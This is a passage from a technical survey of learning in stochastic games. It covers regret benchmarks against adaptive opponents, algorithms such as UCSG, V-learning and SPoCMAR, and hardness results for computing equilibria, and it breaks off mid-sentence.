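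Strong monotonicity is a stricter condition of the same kind. It holds when two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, because each firm's profit curves downwards in its own output. One-shot games with finitely many actions never satisfy it, because their payoffs are linear in each player's own probabilities and so have no curvature. According to *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Höfer and Soner (2026) prove that players with continuous actions converge with probability 1 in strongly monotone general-sum stochastic games, even though each player sees only the public state and its own payoffs.

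### A large experiment on games with hidden information

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared policy gradient with competing methods on five two-player zero-sum games in which players cannot see everything. Four were versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which the opponent's moves are hidden, and the fifth was Liar's Dice. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

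Three of the seven algorithms were general-purpose policy gradient methods that include a bonus for mixing and a limit on the size of each update. Of the other four, one was based on fictitious play, one was based on double oracle, which repeatedly adds a best response to an equilibrium among earlier policies, one minimised regret separately at each decision, and one was a policy gradient method designed for such games. For each algorithm in each game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three random seeds, then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds. The 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each took more than 345,000 processor hours in total.

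Rudolph and colleagues computed the exact exploitability (half the duality gap) of the final policies. None of the four rival methods outperformed the general-purpose ones. The regret-based method was uncompetitive in every game, while the fictitious-play method and the specialised one came close in a few. The double-oracle method was also mostly uncompetitive, although some of its runs found an equilibrium in one of the Hex games, where the first player has a deterministic winning strategy. The strength of the mixing bonus mattered greatly, and common software libraries set it to 0.01 or less by default. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that these low defaults may be why the general-purpose methods had a poor reputation in these games.

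Rudolph and colleagues expected policy gradient to do well, tested only one algorithm from each rival family, and note that all the methods still seemed to be improving when the runs ended. The general-purpose methods also did not always get close to equilibrium. One had a final exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe, where a win is worth 1. A regret-based solver that knows the whole game reached an exploitability more than a hundred times lower in 512 iterations.

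The evidence bears on stochastic games only indirectly. A zero-sum stochastic game with a fixed number of rounds is also a game of imperfect information, because the players move at the same time, but its players observe the full state, which the players in the games tested could not. The policy gradient methods also trained one network to play both sides, so the players were not learning independently. Still, the results suggest that a large enough mixing bonus can replace the unequal speeds used by Daskalakis and colleagues. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) offer some theoretical support in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, where they prove that in self-play a policy gradient method comes close, at some point during learning, to an equilibrium of the game with such a bonus included.

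## What can one player guarantee against an opponent it does not control?

The methods described so far reach an equilibrium when all players follow them, or learn a best response when the other players keep their policies fixed. A player who controls only its own actions cannot rely on either condition. The opponent may know the player's algorithm, and may change its own policy at any time without ever settling on one. The player can still try to guarantee itself a payoff, and theorists express such guarantees as bounds on regret. The strength of a guarantee depends on the benchmark against which regret is measured.

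### Three benchmarks

Let two players meet in $K$ episodes and use the policies $\pi_k$ and $\nu_k$ in episode $k$. Write $V(\pi,\nu)$ for player 1's expected payoff in an episode and $V^*$ for the value of the zero-sum game. Player 1's regret to the game value, regret to the best fixed policy, and policy regret are, in that order,

$$\sum_k\big[V^*-V(\pi_k,\nu_k)\big],$$

$$\max_\pi\sum_k\big[V(\pi,\nu_k)-V(\pi_k,\nu_k)\big],$$

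$$\max_\pi\sum_k\big[V(\pi,f_k(\pi,\dots,\pi))-V(\pi_k,\nu_k)\big].$$

Here $f_k$ is the rule by which the opponent chooses its policy in episode $k$, based on the policies player 1 has used through that episode. Regret to the best fixed policy evaluates a different $\pi$ against the policies the opponent actually used, while policy regret evaluates $\pi$ against the policies the opponent would have used if player 1 had played $\pi$ from the beginning.

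The three differ in the two-state example. The table gives player 1's discounted payoff when play starts in state 1 and its regret for that one run.

| Opponent in state 1 | Player 1's policy | Payoff | Regret to the game value | Regret to the best fixed policy | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks action 1 | Equilibrium | 0.877 | 0 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Best-responds to player 1's policy, and picks action 1 if indifferent | Equilibrium | 0.877 | 0 | 0.456 | 0 |
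| Best-responds to player 1's policy, and picks action 1 if indifferent | Always action 1 | 0 | 0.877 | 2.000 | 0.877 |

In the first row, the equilibrium policy has no regret relative to the game value but earns 0.456 less than the best response, which is worth 4/3. The best-responding opponent also picks action 1 against the equilibrium policy, but if player 1 tried to exploit this, the opponent would switch to action 2 and player 1 would earn nothing. The equilibrium policy therefore has zero policy regret against this opponent.

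Regret to the best fixed policy is never smaller than regret to the game value, because an equilibrium policy is a fixed policy that earns at least $V^*$ against any opponent. Policy regret can be larger or smaller than regret to the best fixed policy. Suppose the opponent in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma copies the player's previous action. A player who always defects earns 1 per round after the first, because the opponent then defects too. Defecting is the best fixed action against the opponent's actual play, so the player has zero regret to the best fixed policy, even though always cooperating would have earned 3 per round.

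### Earning the game value by optimism

A player who wants to earn the game value has to learn the game while playing it. It cannot explore freely, because it observes a joint action only if the opponent chooses the matching action. The usual remedy is optimism, as in the self-play methods of Bai and Jin. The player finds the most favourable game that fits its data and plays a policy that would guarantee the value of that game. If its payoffs are lower than that value, it must have met joint actions it was wrong about, and it learns from them.

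Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max (2002) is a simple version. The player treats every joint action it has seen too few times as if it led to the highest possible payoff in every later round. Once it has seen a joint action often enough, it uses the observed payoffs and transition frequencies instead.

If a player uses a discounted version of this rule in the two-state example and the opponent always picks action 1, the player soon knows both joint actions in which the opponent does so. It still values the joint actions in which the opponent picks action 2 at 2, the value of getting the highest payoff in every round. It therefore guards only against action 1, by always picking action 1 itself, and earns 4/3. If the opponent then switches to action 2, the player earns 0 for a while, but each such round gives it a sample of an unfamiliar joint action, so these losses cannot last long. Once the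 player knows the whole game, it plays the equilibrium policy and keeps to it even if the opponent returns to action 1 for good, after which the player earns only 0.877.

Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, replaced the fixed threshold with confidence intervals. Their algorithm, UCSG, plays a zero-sum game with average payoffs for $T$ rounds without a restart, and it observes the opponent's actions. It works in phases:

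1. The player estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, and considers every game whose probabilities lie within the confidence intervals.
2. It picks the game with the highest value among these, and a stationary policy that guarantees nearly that value in it.
3. It plays this policy until its count for some state and joint action has doubled.

In step 2, the player solves an enlarged game in which it chooses both its action and transition probabilities from within the intervals.

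Low regret also requires that early mistakes can be undone. If the opponent can lock the player into a bad state, a player who does not yet know the game may walk into the trap and lose a fixed amount in every later round. Wei and colleagues rule this out by limiting travel times. Under their stronger condition, the expected time from any state to any other is at most $D$ whatever stationary policies the two players use. With $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, regret to the game value is then at most of order

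$$D^3S^5A + DS\sqrt{AT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Their weaker condition requires only that, for every stationary policy of the opponent, the player has some policy that reaches any given state within $D$ rounds on average. The bound then becomes $(DS^2A)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$.

The two-state example meets neither condition, because an opponent who always picks action 2 keeps play in state 1. If we change the game so that play moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability at least 0.1 after every joint action, both conditions hold with $D=10$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million rounds are then 168,000 under the stronger condition and 54,000 under the weaker one. The $\sqrt T$ bound, which requires the stronger condition, becomes the smaller of the two only after about ten million rounds, because its first term is large.

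Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, obtained $\sqrt T$ growth under the weaker condition. Their player starts with a prior distribution over the transition probabilities and updates it by Bayes' rule. At the start of each phase, it draws one game at random from its current distribution, computes an equilibrium policy for that game, and plays it. The phase ends when a count has doubled or the phase has lasted longer than the previous one. The random draw replaces optimism because, given the data so far, the true game and the drawn game have the same distribution, so their values are equal on average.

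The regret bound is of order $MS\sqrt{AT}$, where $M$ is an upper limit on the difference in value between the best and worst starting states. The player must know $M$ in advance, and it need not exceed $D$. The bound limits the average regret over games drawn from the prior, while the bounds for UCSG limit the regret in each particular game. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues describe UCSG as the only earlier algorithm with a regret bound in this setting, but Wei and colleagues credit R-max with a weaker one.

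Both methods store an estimated probability for every state, joint action and next state. With 100 states and five actions per player, this takes 250,000 numbers. *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (Cravic, Gast and Gaujal, 2023) introduces DONQ-learning, which stores a Q-function with 2,500 entries instead. DONQ-learning is a form of Q-learning with a bonus for uncertainty. Much like minimax-Q, it values the next state by its auxiliary game. Because average payoffs provide no contraction, the player learns the values of a discounted game with a discount factor close to 1. Under Wei and colleagues' weaker condition, the values of any two states in that game differ by at most $D$, no matter how close the discount factor is to 1.

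The expected regret of DONQ-learning grows as $T^{2/3}$, while the bound that holds with high probability in a single run grows as $T^{3/4}$. After a million rounds, these powers are 10,000 and about 32,000. The gap comes from a random term, present because the opponent may be weak, that averages to zero over many runs but can be large in one run.

### Playing without seeing the opponent's actions

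A player who does not see the opponent's actions cannot estimate the transition probabilities, however long it plays, because it never knows which joint action produced which move. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, showed that it can still approach the game value. Their algorithm, V-OL, keeps one number $V_h(s)$ for each state $s$ and step $h$ of an episode. On the $t$-th visit to $s$ at step $h$, the player receives $r$, arrives in $s'$ and updates

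$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),$$

where the bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks as visits accumulate. To choose its actions, the player runs follow the regularised leader with an entropy bonus separately in each state, using estimated payoffs and giving recent estimates more weight.

The speed at which the player forgets is decisive. An earlier version of the method, designed for self-play, used $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ in episodes of $H$ steps, and the bound that Tian and colleagues derive for it against an arbitrary opponent grows in proportion to $K$. V-OL uses $(GH+1)/(GH+t)$ with a tunable $G\ge1$. With $A$ now counting only the player's own actions, the main terms of its regret bound are

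$$\sqrt{G H^5 S A K}+\frac{KH}{G}.$$

With a larger $G$, the estimates follow the opponent more closely but use fewer observations. The best choice of $G$ gives regret of order $K^{2/3}$.

This bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has, so a player can treat several opponents as one. By contrast, the size of a Q-function over joint actions grows exponentially with the number of opponents. With several opponents, the benchmark is the payoff the player can secure even if all the others collude against it.

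When the player sees the opponent's actions, Tian and colleagues obtain $\sqrt K$ regret with a Q-learning method. Until 2026, nobody knew whether a player who cannot see those actions could do better than $K^{2/3}$.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, first made the benchmark more demanding. They compare the player's payoff with the empirical game value, which is the value of a restricted game where the opponent may use in each state only the policies it used there during the $K$ episodes. If the opponent never changes its policy, this value is what a best response earns, which is 4/3 against the opponent who always picks action 1. If that opponent always picked action 2 in a single episode, the value would fall to 0.877, because the restricted game would then include both actions.

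Their algorithm restarts its estimates when the opponent seems to have changed. Up to logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the game, its regret to the empirical game value is at most

$$\min\big\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\},$$

where $C$ measures how much the opponent's policies vary and $L$ counts its changes of policy. The player doesn't need to know either number. With a million episodes and four changes of policy, $\sqrt{LK}$ is 2,000, compared with 10,000 for $K^{2/3}$. If the opponent varies its policy constantly, the bound is still of order $K^{2/3}$.

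Later in 2026 the same group removed this worst case. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, prove a regret bound of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ against every opponent. No algorithm can improve its dependence on $K$ or $A$ by more than logarithmic factors. They also show why methods that learn state by state fall short of this bound. Suppose play always passes through the same second-step state, where the player has only one action. The opponent causes no loss there for 990,000 episodes, then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average loss for that state never rises above 0.01, so the estimated losses passed to the player's first-step rule add up to less than 100, while the actual losses add up to 10,000. Forgetting old losses faster would shorten this lag but make the estimates noisier. For the restarting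 method with a fixed forgetting rate, Liu and colleagues construct games in which the regret is at least of order $K^{2/3}$.

The new algorithm instead evaluates whole tables of predictions, each assigning a future loss to every state, and learns a separate policy for each table. After every episode, a table loses weight if it predicted a smaller loss for a state than the loss that followed plus its prediction for the next state. In each state, the player mixes the tables' policies, with weights that limit the worst-case gap between predicted and real losses. There may be $(HK+1)^S$ tables, which is about $10^{37}$ for ten states, five steps and a thousand episodes. So the player has enough information for $\sqrt K$ regret, but no known method achieves it in polynomial time.

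Seeing the opponent's actions helps the player much more when the game has a single state. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves that a player who sees them can keep its regret relative to the value of any fixed payoff table to order $\log^2 T$, whereas a player who doesn't see them cannot avoid regret of order $\sqrt T$ even for some two-by-two tables.

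### Why the best fixed policy is so hard to match

All these algorithms may fail to exploit a weak opponent. In a one-shot game, a player can also keep its regret against the best fixed action low, whatever the opponent does. In a game with several states, achieving low regret can take a number of episodes exponential in the episode length.

Tian and colleagues prove this with a game that works like a combination lock. An episode has $H$ steps, and at each step the player is in one of two states, labelled 0 and 1. One of the two lies on a winning path, and only a player still on that path at the end can earn the high payoff. A secret code of $H$ bits, the same in every episode, determines the right action at each step. In a state labelled 0 the right action is the code's bit for that step, and in a state labelled 1 it is the opposite. The opponent assigns the labels at random before each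 episode and steers the transitions with actions the player cannot see.

The labels therefore don't tell the player whether it is still on the path. It learns only at the end whether all its choices were right. This is like trying $2^H$ codes one at a time, while the best fixed policy in hindsight enters the right code in every episode. The regret is at least of order $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},\,K\}$. With 30 steps, it grows in proportion to $K$ until about a billion episodes have passed.

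The lock depends on hidden actions, but *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves that the problem can remain hard when the player sees the opponent's actions. In its first construction, the opponent imitates a partially observable decision process, whose true state the player never sees. The opponent follows one fixed policy that remembers the whole episode so far. At every second step, its action alone determines the next state, which it draws with the probabilities that the process would give to the next observation. The player learns nothing extra from seeing this action, because it only names the new state, which the player sees anyway. Some partially observable processes take exponentially many episodes to learn, so the regret is at least of order $\min\{K,2^H\}$, even with a constant number of states and actions.

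The lower bound doesn't require an opponent with memory. In the second construction, the opponent draws one of $H$ policies at random before each episode, and each policy depends only on the state and the step. The player then faces one of $H$ environments without knowing which. The lower bound is only a factor of $H$ smaller than in the first construction.

In their November paper, Liu, Luo and colleagues describe low regret to the best fixed policy as well established for players who see the opponent's actions. However, the work they discuss on that setting concerns regret to the game value, and the constructions of Liu, Wang and Jin rule out low regret to the best fixed policy unless the number of episodes is exponential in $H$.

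A player may be unable to compute good play in polynomial time even when it knows a lot about the game and its opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin consider a player that knows the transition probabilities and faces an opponent that chooses from a known list of about $H$ policies and reveals its choice after every episode. In this setting, a polynomial-time algorithm with low regret to the best fixed policy could be used to solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. In outline, the player's policy sets the values and each of the opponent's policies tests one clause, so a policy that does well against all of them satisfies the whole list.

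### When the opponent reveals its policy

With unlimited computing time, a player who learns the opponent's policy after each episode can match the best fixed policy. Once it has a good estimate of the transition probabilities, it can use the opponent's policy to work out what any other policy of its own would have earned in that episode.

Liu, Wang and Jin treat each policy in a comparison class as one action of a one-shot game. The player draws a policy, plays the episode, and sees which policy the opponent used. It then computes an optimistic estimate of what every policy in the class would have earned, and gives exponentially more probability to those with higher totals. The regret against the best policy that depends only on the state and the step is of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$, where $A$ again counts joint actions. This holds even if the opponent's policies depend on the history of the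 episode. With five states, two actions and ten steps there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies of this kind, about a quadrillion, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, about 35. The player still has to keep a weight for each policy, as the 3-SAT result would suggest.

If the benchmark also includes policies that depend on the history of the episode, the class is far too large for this method unless the opponent uses only a few different policies. When the opponent does use only a few, the best policy in hindsight is a best response to some mixture of them, so the player needs to consider only such best responses.

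If the opponent uses many policies, the benchmark becomes unreasonable. Liu, Wang and Jin give an example with one state and two actions per player, in which the player earns 1 if the two actions match at the last step and nothing otherwise. The opponent chooses its $H$ actions at random before each episode, so no player can expect more than 1/2 per episode. But if $H=30$ and there have been a million episodes, nearly every episode began with a different sequence of 29 opponent actions. A policy chosen afterwards can use that sequence to look up the last action, and it earns almost 1 per episode. The player's regret is therefore large even though it could not have done better.

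### Opponents who react

Fixed-policy benchmarks of both kinds replay what the opponent did, which makes little sense if the opponent was responding to the player. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret in episodic stochastic games where the player sees the opponent's actions. Its results show how much one has to assume about the opponent's reactions before a player can learn from them.

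An opponent with unlimited memory can punish the player for its first policy in every later episode, making policy regret grow linearly in the number of episodes $T$. An opponent that reacts only to the player's last $m$ policies, including the current one, can still change how it reacts from episode to episode. This lets it imitate the randomly drawn environments of Liu, Wang and Jin, so the regret can again be exponential in $H$.

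A fixed reaction rule doesn't help either if the rule is arbitrary. The opponent may respond quite differently to two nearly identical policies, so the player learns nothing about a policy without trying it. The regret is at least of order $T$ until the player has had time to try every policy. Even if the opponent reveals its policies, the player still doesn't know how it would react to policies the player has not used.

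Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two sequences of the player's recent policies agree in some state at some step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. In the example with five states, two actions and ten steps, a player limited to deterministic policies has about a quadrillion policies but needs to learn only 100 reactions, one for each state, step and action.

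When the opponent reacts only to the current policy, optimistic estimates of its reactions and of the transition probabilities give policy regret of order $\sqrt T$. An opponent with a longer memory goes on reacting to old policies for a while after each change. The player therefore changes policy rarely, and plays each new one for $m-1$ episodes before it starts collecting data. The regret is still of order $\sqrt T$, but the bound contains the factor $1/\sqrt{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state and action. If that probability is one in ten thousand, the factor is 100. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^*$ is necessary but could not prove it. Both algorithms must search through all the player's policies, so they are practical only for very small games.

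*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the approach to games in which neither player sees the state. The opponent's reactions must vary smoothly with the player's policy, and short sequences of observations must be informative enough to tell different games apart. The player picks the most favourable model that fits its data and keeps to one policy for up to $2^e$ episodes in the $e$-th phase, ending the phase early if the observations contradict the model. The player's policy regret is again of order $\sqrt T$, and no algorithm can achieve slower growth, even against an opponent who never changes its policy. The opponent's memory length $m$ adds only a term proportional to $m\log T$. The guarantee also extends to an opponent with unlimited memory, provided that the influence of old policies fades geometrically.

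Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would be consistent, since it gains nothing by reacting arbitrarily. But an opponent that looks ahead can have good reason to break the condition. If it knows that the player will be careless in some later state, it may accept a small loss now to get there, which it would not do if the player were careful in that state. Its current action then depends on what the player will do later, even though the player's policy in the current state is the same in both cases. Arora's smoothness condition has the same limitation, because it compares only what the opponent can expect the player to do at the current step.

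In a zero-sum game, the player does not need such conditions if the opponent always best-responds to the player's current policy. Policy regret then equals regret to the game value, as in the last two rows of the table, and the optimistic algorithms apply. In a general-sum game, the benchmark against a best-responding opponent is the most the player could earn by committing to a policy first and letting the opponent respond. An opponent that looks ahead in such a game may not satisfy the assumptions of either theorem.

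## If every player keeps its regret low, does play reach an equilibrium?

A player facing an arbitrary opponent may need exponentially many episodes to keep its regret against the best fixed policy low. Opponents who run the same algorithm might be easier, since each is only trying to lower its own regret. Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* that researchers had largely overlooked this case.

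Low regret in self-play would be enough for an equilibrium, but it is hard to achieve. Suppose the players choose their policies independently in each of $T$ episodes, then pick one episode at random and replay its policies. The replay is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE exactly when every player's regret is at most $\varepsilon T$, for the same reason as in a one-shot game.

### Low regret in every state is not enough

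A natural approach is for each player to run a separate no-regret method in each state, with the immediate payoff plus the continuation value as its payoff. To see what this achieves, Yorulmaz and colleagues split a player's regret against a policy $\mu$ into contributions from single decisions. In terms of payoffs, the regret in a game of $H$ steps is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^{\mu}_{t}(\tau)\sum_a q_t(s_\tau,a)\,\big(\mu(a\mid\tau)-\pi_t(a\mid s_\tau)\big).$$

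Here $\tau$ is a history up to step $h$, $s_\tau$ is the state where it ends, and $\pi_t$ and $q_t$ are the player's policy and local Q-function in episode $t$. The weight $d^\mu_t(\tau)$ is the probability of that history if the player uses $\mu$ and the others use their policies from episode $t$. A no-regret method in state $s_\tau$ keeps the sum over episodes small when all episodes have the same weight. But these weights depend on the deviation $\mu$, and they change whenever the other players change their policies.

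Suppose a player can enter a room only if its opponent leaves the door open, which the opponent does in odd-numbered episodes. In the room, going left gives a reward of 1 in odd episodes and 0 in even ones, and going right gives the reverse. After every episode, the player learns what reward each action would have given, even if it couldn't enter. If it chooses left and right with equal probability, it has no regret in that room, because each action's average reward over all episodes is 1/2. But the player enters only in odd episodes, when always going left would have given 1 instead of an expected 1/2, so its actual regret averages 1/4 per episode.

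It also matters which policies regret is measured against. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, and the best policy in hindsight need not be Markov. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) gives an example with one state and two steps. Player 1 earns 1/2 in the first step if player 2 picks action 1, and 1/2 in the second step if their actions match. In each episode, player 2 picks one of two actions with equal probability and plays it in both steps. Every Markov policy earns player 1 an average of 1/2, but player 1 can average 3/4 by using its first payoff to work out which action player 2 will repeat.

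### V-learning

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, deal with the changing weights by changing what the players do after learning. The learning phase is the self-play method from which Tian and colleagues developed V-OL. Each player updates its values $V_h(s)$ as in V-OL, but with step size $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ on the $t$-th visit. The values start at their maximum, $H+1-h$, and the player caps them there. To choose actions at each state and step, the player can use any suitable bandit algorithm, a no-regret method that needs only the payoff of the action it chose. After receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the player gives this algorithm the loss $(H-r-V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ for the chosen action.

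However, the equilibrium uses policies from throughout learning, not just the final ones. To play it, the players draw one of the $K$ learning episodes, $k$, at random. On reaching state $s$ at step $h$, they look up the $t$ visits to $s$ at that step before episode $k$. They choose the $i$-th visit with probability $\alpha_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}(1-\alpha_j)$ and act on the policies they had then. The episode of that visit becomes the new $k$, and they repeat this at the next step. In a ten-step game with 100 earlier visits, the last seven visits together have about half of the probability.

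All players must choose the same visit, so they need a shared random seed, which they can exchange once before play. The seed correlates their actions, and the result is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

This procedure weights past visits correctly because $V_h(s)$ averages past outcomes with the same probabilities that the players use to choose a visit. A deviating player may reach unusual states, but in each one it faces a mixture of policies that its bandit algorithm there has already learned against, in the same proportions. It also gains little from working out which episode the others have just replayed, because they draw again at every step.

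With any number of players, V-learning reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE in about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions any one player has. This is the same bound as for two-player zero-sum games. The best earlier bound, for a central learner, was $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$, which contains the product of all the players' action counts. For ten players with ten actions each, ten states, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, V-learning's expression equals $10^9$ and the earlier one equals $10^{18}$. If the players use bandit algorithms with the stricter benchmark that replaces each action by another, they reach a correlated equilibrium, but the bound grows by a factor of $A$. In two-player zero-sum games, the players can replay their records separately, without a seed, to get an approximate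 Nash equilibrium.

V-learning's output is awkward to store because it depends on the whole record of learning. V-learning also doesn't guarantee a player low regret during learning.

Players using V-learning can learn faster when they have a little more information. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) studies games in which a player's immediate payoff depends on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as total electricity demand. A player who knows its own payoff function and observes the aggregate can calculate the immediate payoff of every action, though it still learns the continuation value only for the action it took. The algorithm also predicts the next aggregate from past ones and waits longer before updating values when the aggregate fluctuates a lot. The general bound on the number of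 episodes has the same order as V-learning's, so the improvement depends on how predictable the aggregate is. In a simulated electricity grid, the players ended with less to gain from deviating than under earlier variants of V-learning.

### Stationary equilibria are hard to compute

A stationary CCE would be far simpler to describe, since it consists of one distribution over joint actions for each state, whatever the step or the history. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that computing an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as it is in one-shot games. A stationary CCE, however, is harder to compute than a CCE of a one-shot game. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that computing a stationary CCE to within a fixed accuracy is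 PPAD-hard, even with two players and a discount factor of 1/2.

Their proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player's action matters in each state. Correlation has no effect in these games, so every stationary CCE gives a stationary Nash equilibrium. The probability of action 1 in a state can represent the value on a wire in a circuit, and other states can act as gates. Suppose player 1 controls state X, and player 2 earns 1 whenever player 1 picks action 1 there. In state Y, player 2 can pick action 0, which leads to X, or action 1, which pays what X would be worth if player 1 picked each action half the time. Player 2 therefore picks action 0 in Y if player 1 nearly always picks action 1 in X, and action 1 if player 1 nearly always picks action 0. Y then works as a NOT gate, carrying the opposite value to X. Daskalakis and colleagues connect gates into circuits for which finding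 consistent values is PPAD-hard.

This proof requires that no player gains by deviating, whatever the starting state. If the condition applies only to the given starting distribution, the hardness result depends on either an accuracy requirement that tightens as the number of states grows or an additional conjecture about PPAD.

Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, show that the hardness persists without turn-taking, in games where one player controls all the transitions and a CCE need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium. In each state that represents a wire, player 2 earns 1 for matching player 1, the controller. If the controller nearly always picks the same action, player 2 must nearly always copy it, since otherwise player 2 would gain by committing to that action. The controller's payoff there depends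 mainly on player 2's action, so its choice depends on where play goes next, and the transitions implement the gates.

Games with a single controller become tractable if the players can draw a shared seed once, before play starts. The controller's payoff is linear in the shares of time it spends on each state and action, as in Etesami's games with separate states. Once those shares are fixed, each other player's payoff is linear in its own policy. All the players can therefore run efficient no-regret methods over stationary policies. They then use the seed to pick one round of learning and follow that round's policies throughout play. The result is a CCE against deviations to fixed stationary policies. It is not a stationary CCE, because the seed links what the players do in different states.

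### Letting the policy depend on the step

Another way round the hardness is to allow a different joint distribution at each step. If the whole game is known, such a CCE is easy to compute by solving the last step first and working backwards. Daskalakis and colleagues give a method for learning one, SPoCMAR, which runs in stages:

1. Starting with the last step, the players learn one step at a time. To reach step $h$ they use joint policies from earlier stages, each of which reaches some state often, and also try random actions. At step $h$, each player follows a bandit algorithm for the current state.
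2. The policy for that state and step is to pick one of the joint actions taken there at random. Its value is the average of the payoff plus the value of the next state. Pairs of state and step that the players have not yet learned to reach get the highest possible value, as in R-max.
3. The players try out the complete policy. If it often reaches a new pair, they store it and start another stage. Otherwise they stop.

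While the players learn step $h$, the values of all later steps stay fixed, but the bound on the number of episodes is about $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$, where $A$ is again the largest number of actions of one player. For the ten-player game above, that is $10^{17}$, a hundred million times the figure for V-learning. The players also need shared randomness while they learn, because the stored policies are correlated. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, an overview from October 2026, still lists these two options: V-learning gives up Markov policies, and SPoCMAR keeps them but gives up stationarity.

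### Why independent players cannot all have low regret quickly

Both methods end with correlated play. The original question was whether players who never share randomness can keep their regret low while they learn. Foster and colleagues prove that they cannot do so efficiently. This holds even if a central computer knows the game and writes the players' policies for every episode, provided only that the players randomise independently of one another in each episode.

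The proof turns any method for producing such a list into a method for finding Nash equilibria of one-shot games. Two players repeat a one-shot game for as many steps as they have actions, and the state records their last joint action. Suppose a list of $T$ pairs of independent Markov policies gives both players low regret. Then neither player gains by deviating when a randomly chosen pair, number $t^*$, is in use.

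A deviator that does not know $t^*$ can still watch the other player's actions and, after each step, give more weight to the entries on the list that predicted those actions well. The number of steps it needs to predict them accurately grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and that logarithm is about 14 for a million episodes. It then plays a best response to its predictions for the rest of the episode. If no pair of mixed actions on the list were close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, at least one player could gain a lot by deviating like this, which contradicts its low regret. So the list contains an approximate Nash equilibrium, and one can find it by checking every entry in every state and step. If all of this ran in polynomial time, it would solve PPAD-hard problems in polynomial time.

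If the policies on the list may depend on the history, the argument needs another step, because the other player could notice a deviation and punish it for the rest of the episode, as in the folk theorem. Foster and colleagues add a third player, the "kibitzer" (a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice). At each step of the game, the kibitzer suggests an action to one of the others and receives from that player what the player would have gained by taking it. The others cannot punish the kibitzer, because it always has a suggestion that earns it at least zero. The hardness result for history-dependent policies therefore needs three players, and the two-player case is open.

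A third theorem holds without any assumption about PPAD. If the players don't know the game, any method that gives all $m$ players low regret must either sample the game a number of times exponential in $m$ or use a list of policies whose length is exponential in $m$. In one-shot games, by contrast, players can keep their regret low however many of them there are.

Players with shared randomness can overcome the obstacle by running V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ episodes and replaying its output in the rest, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The hardness results also don't cover regret to the best Markov policy, a weaker benchmark. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm by Erez and colleagues that keeps this regret at order $T^{3/4}$ in self-play, if the players know the game. Yorulmaz and colleagues, who cite a 2025 version of that work, report that the guarantee covers only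 games in which players affect one another's payoffs but not the transitions, and they list the general case as open.

### An independent algorithm with a slow guarantee

Yorulmaz and colleagues show that players can succeed without any shared randomness if they have enough time. Their benchmark allows policies that depend on the whole history. The algorithm deals directly with the changing weights in the regret formula. The weight of a history at step $h$ depends on the others' policies at earlier steps only, so those policies should change slowly. Each player uses a separate step size for each step of the game,

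$$\eta_h=\eta_0\,T^{-\alpha_h},\qquad \alpha_h=\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1},$$

and the policies for the last step move fastest. In every state, the player updates its policy by optimistic mirror descent, a no-regret method that moves gradually and uses the latest Q-values as a forecast of the next ones.

Leaving out constants, the regret that comes from step $h$ is at most

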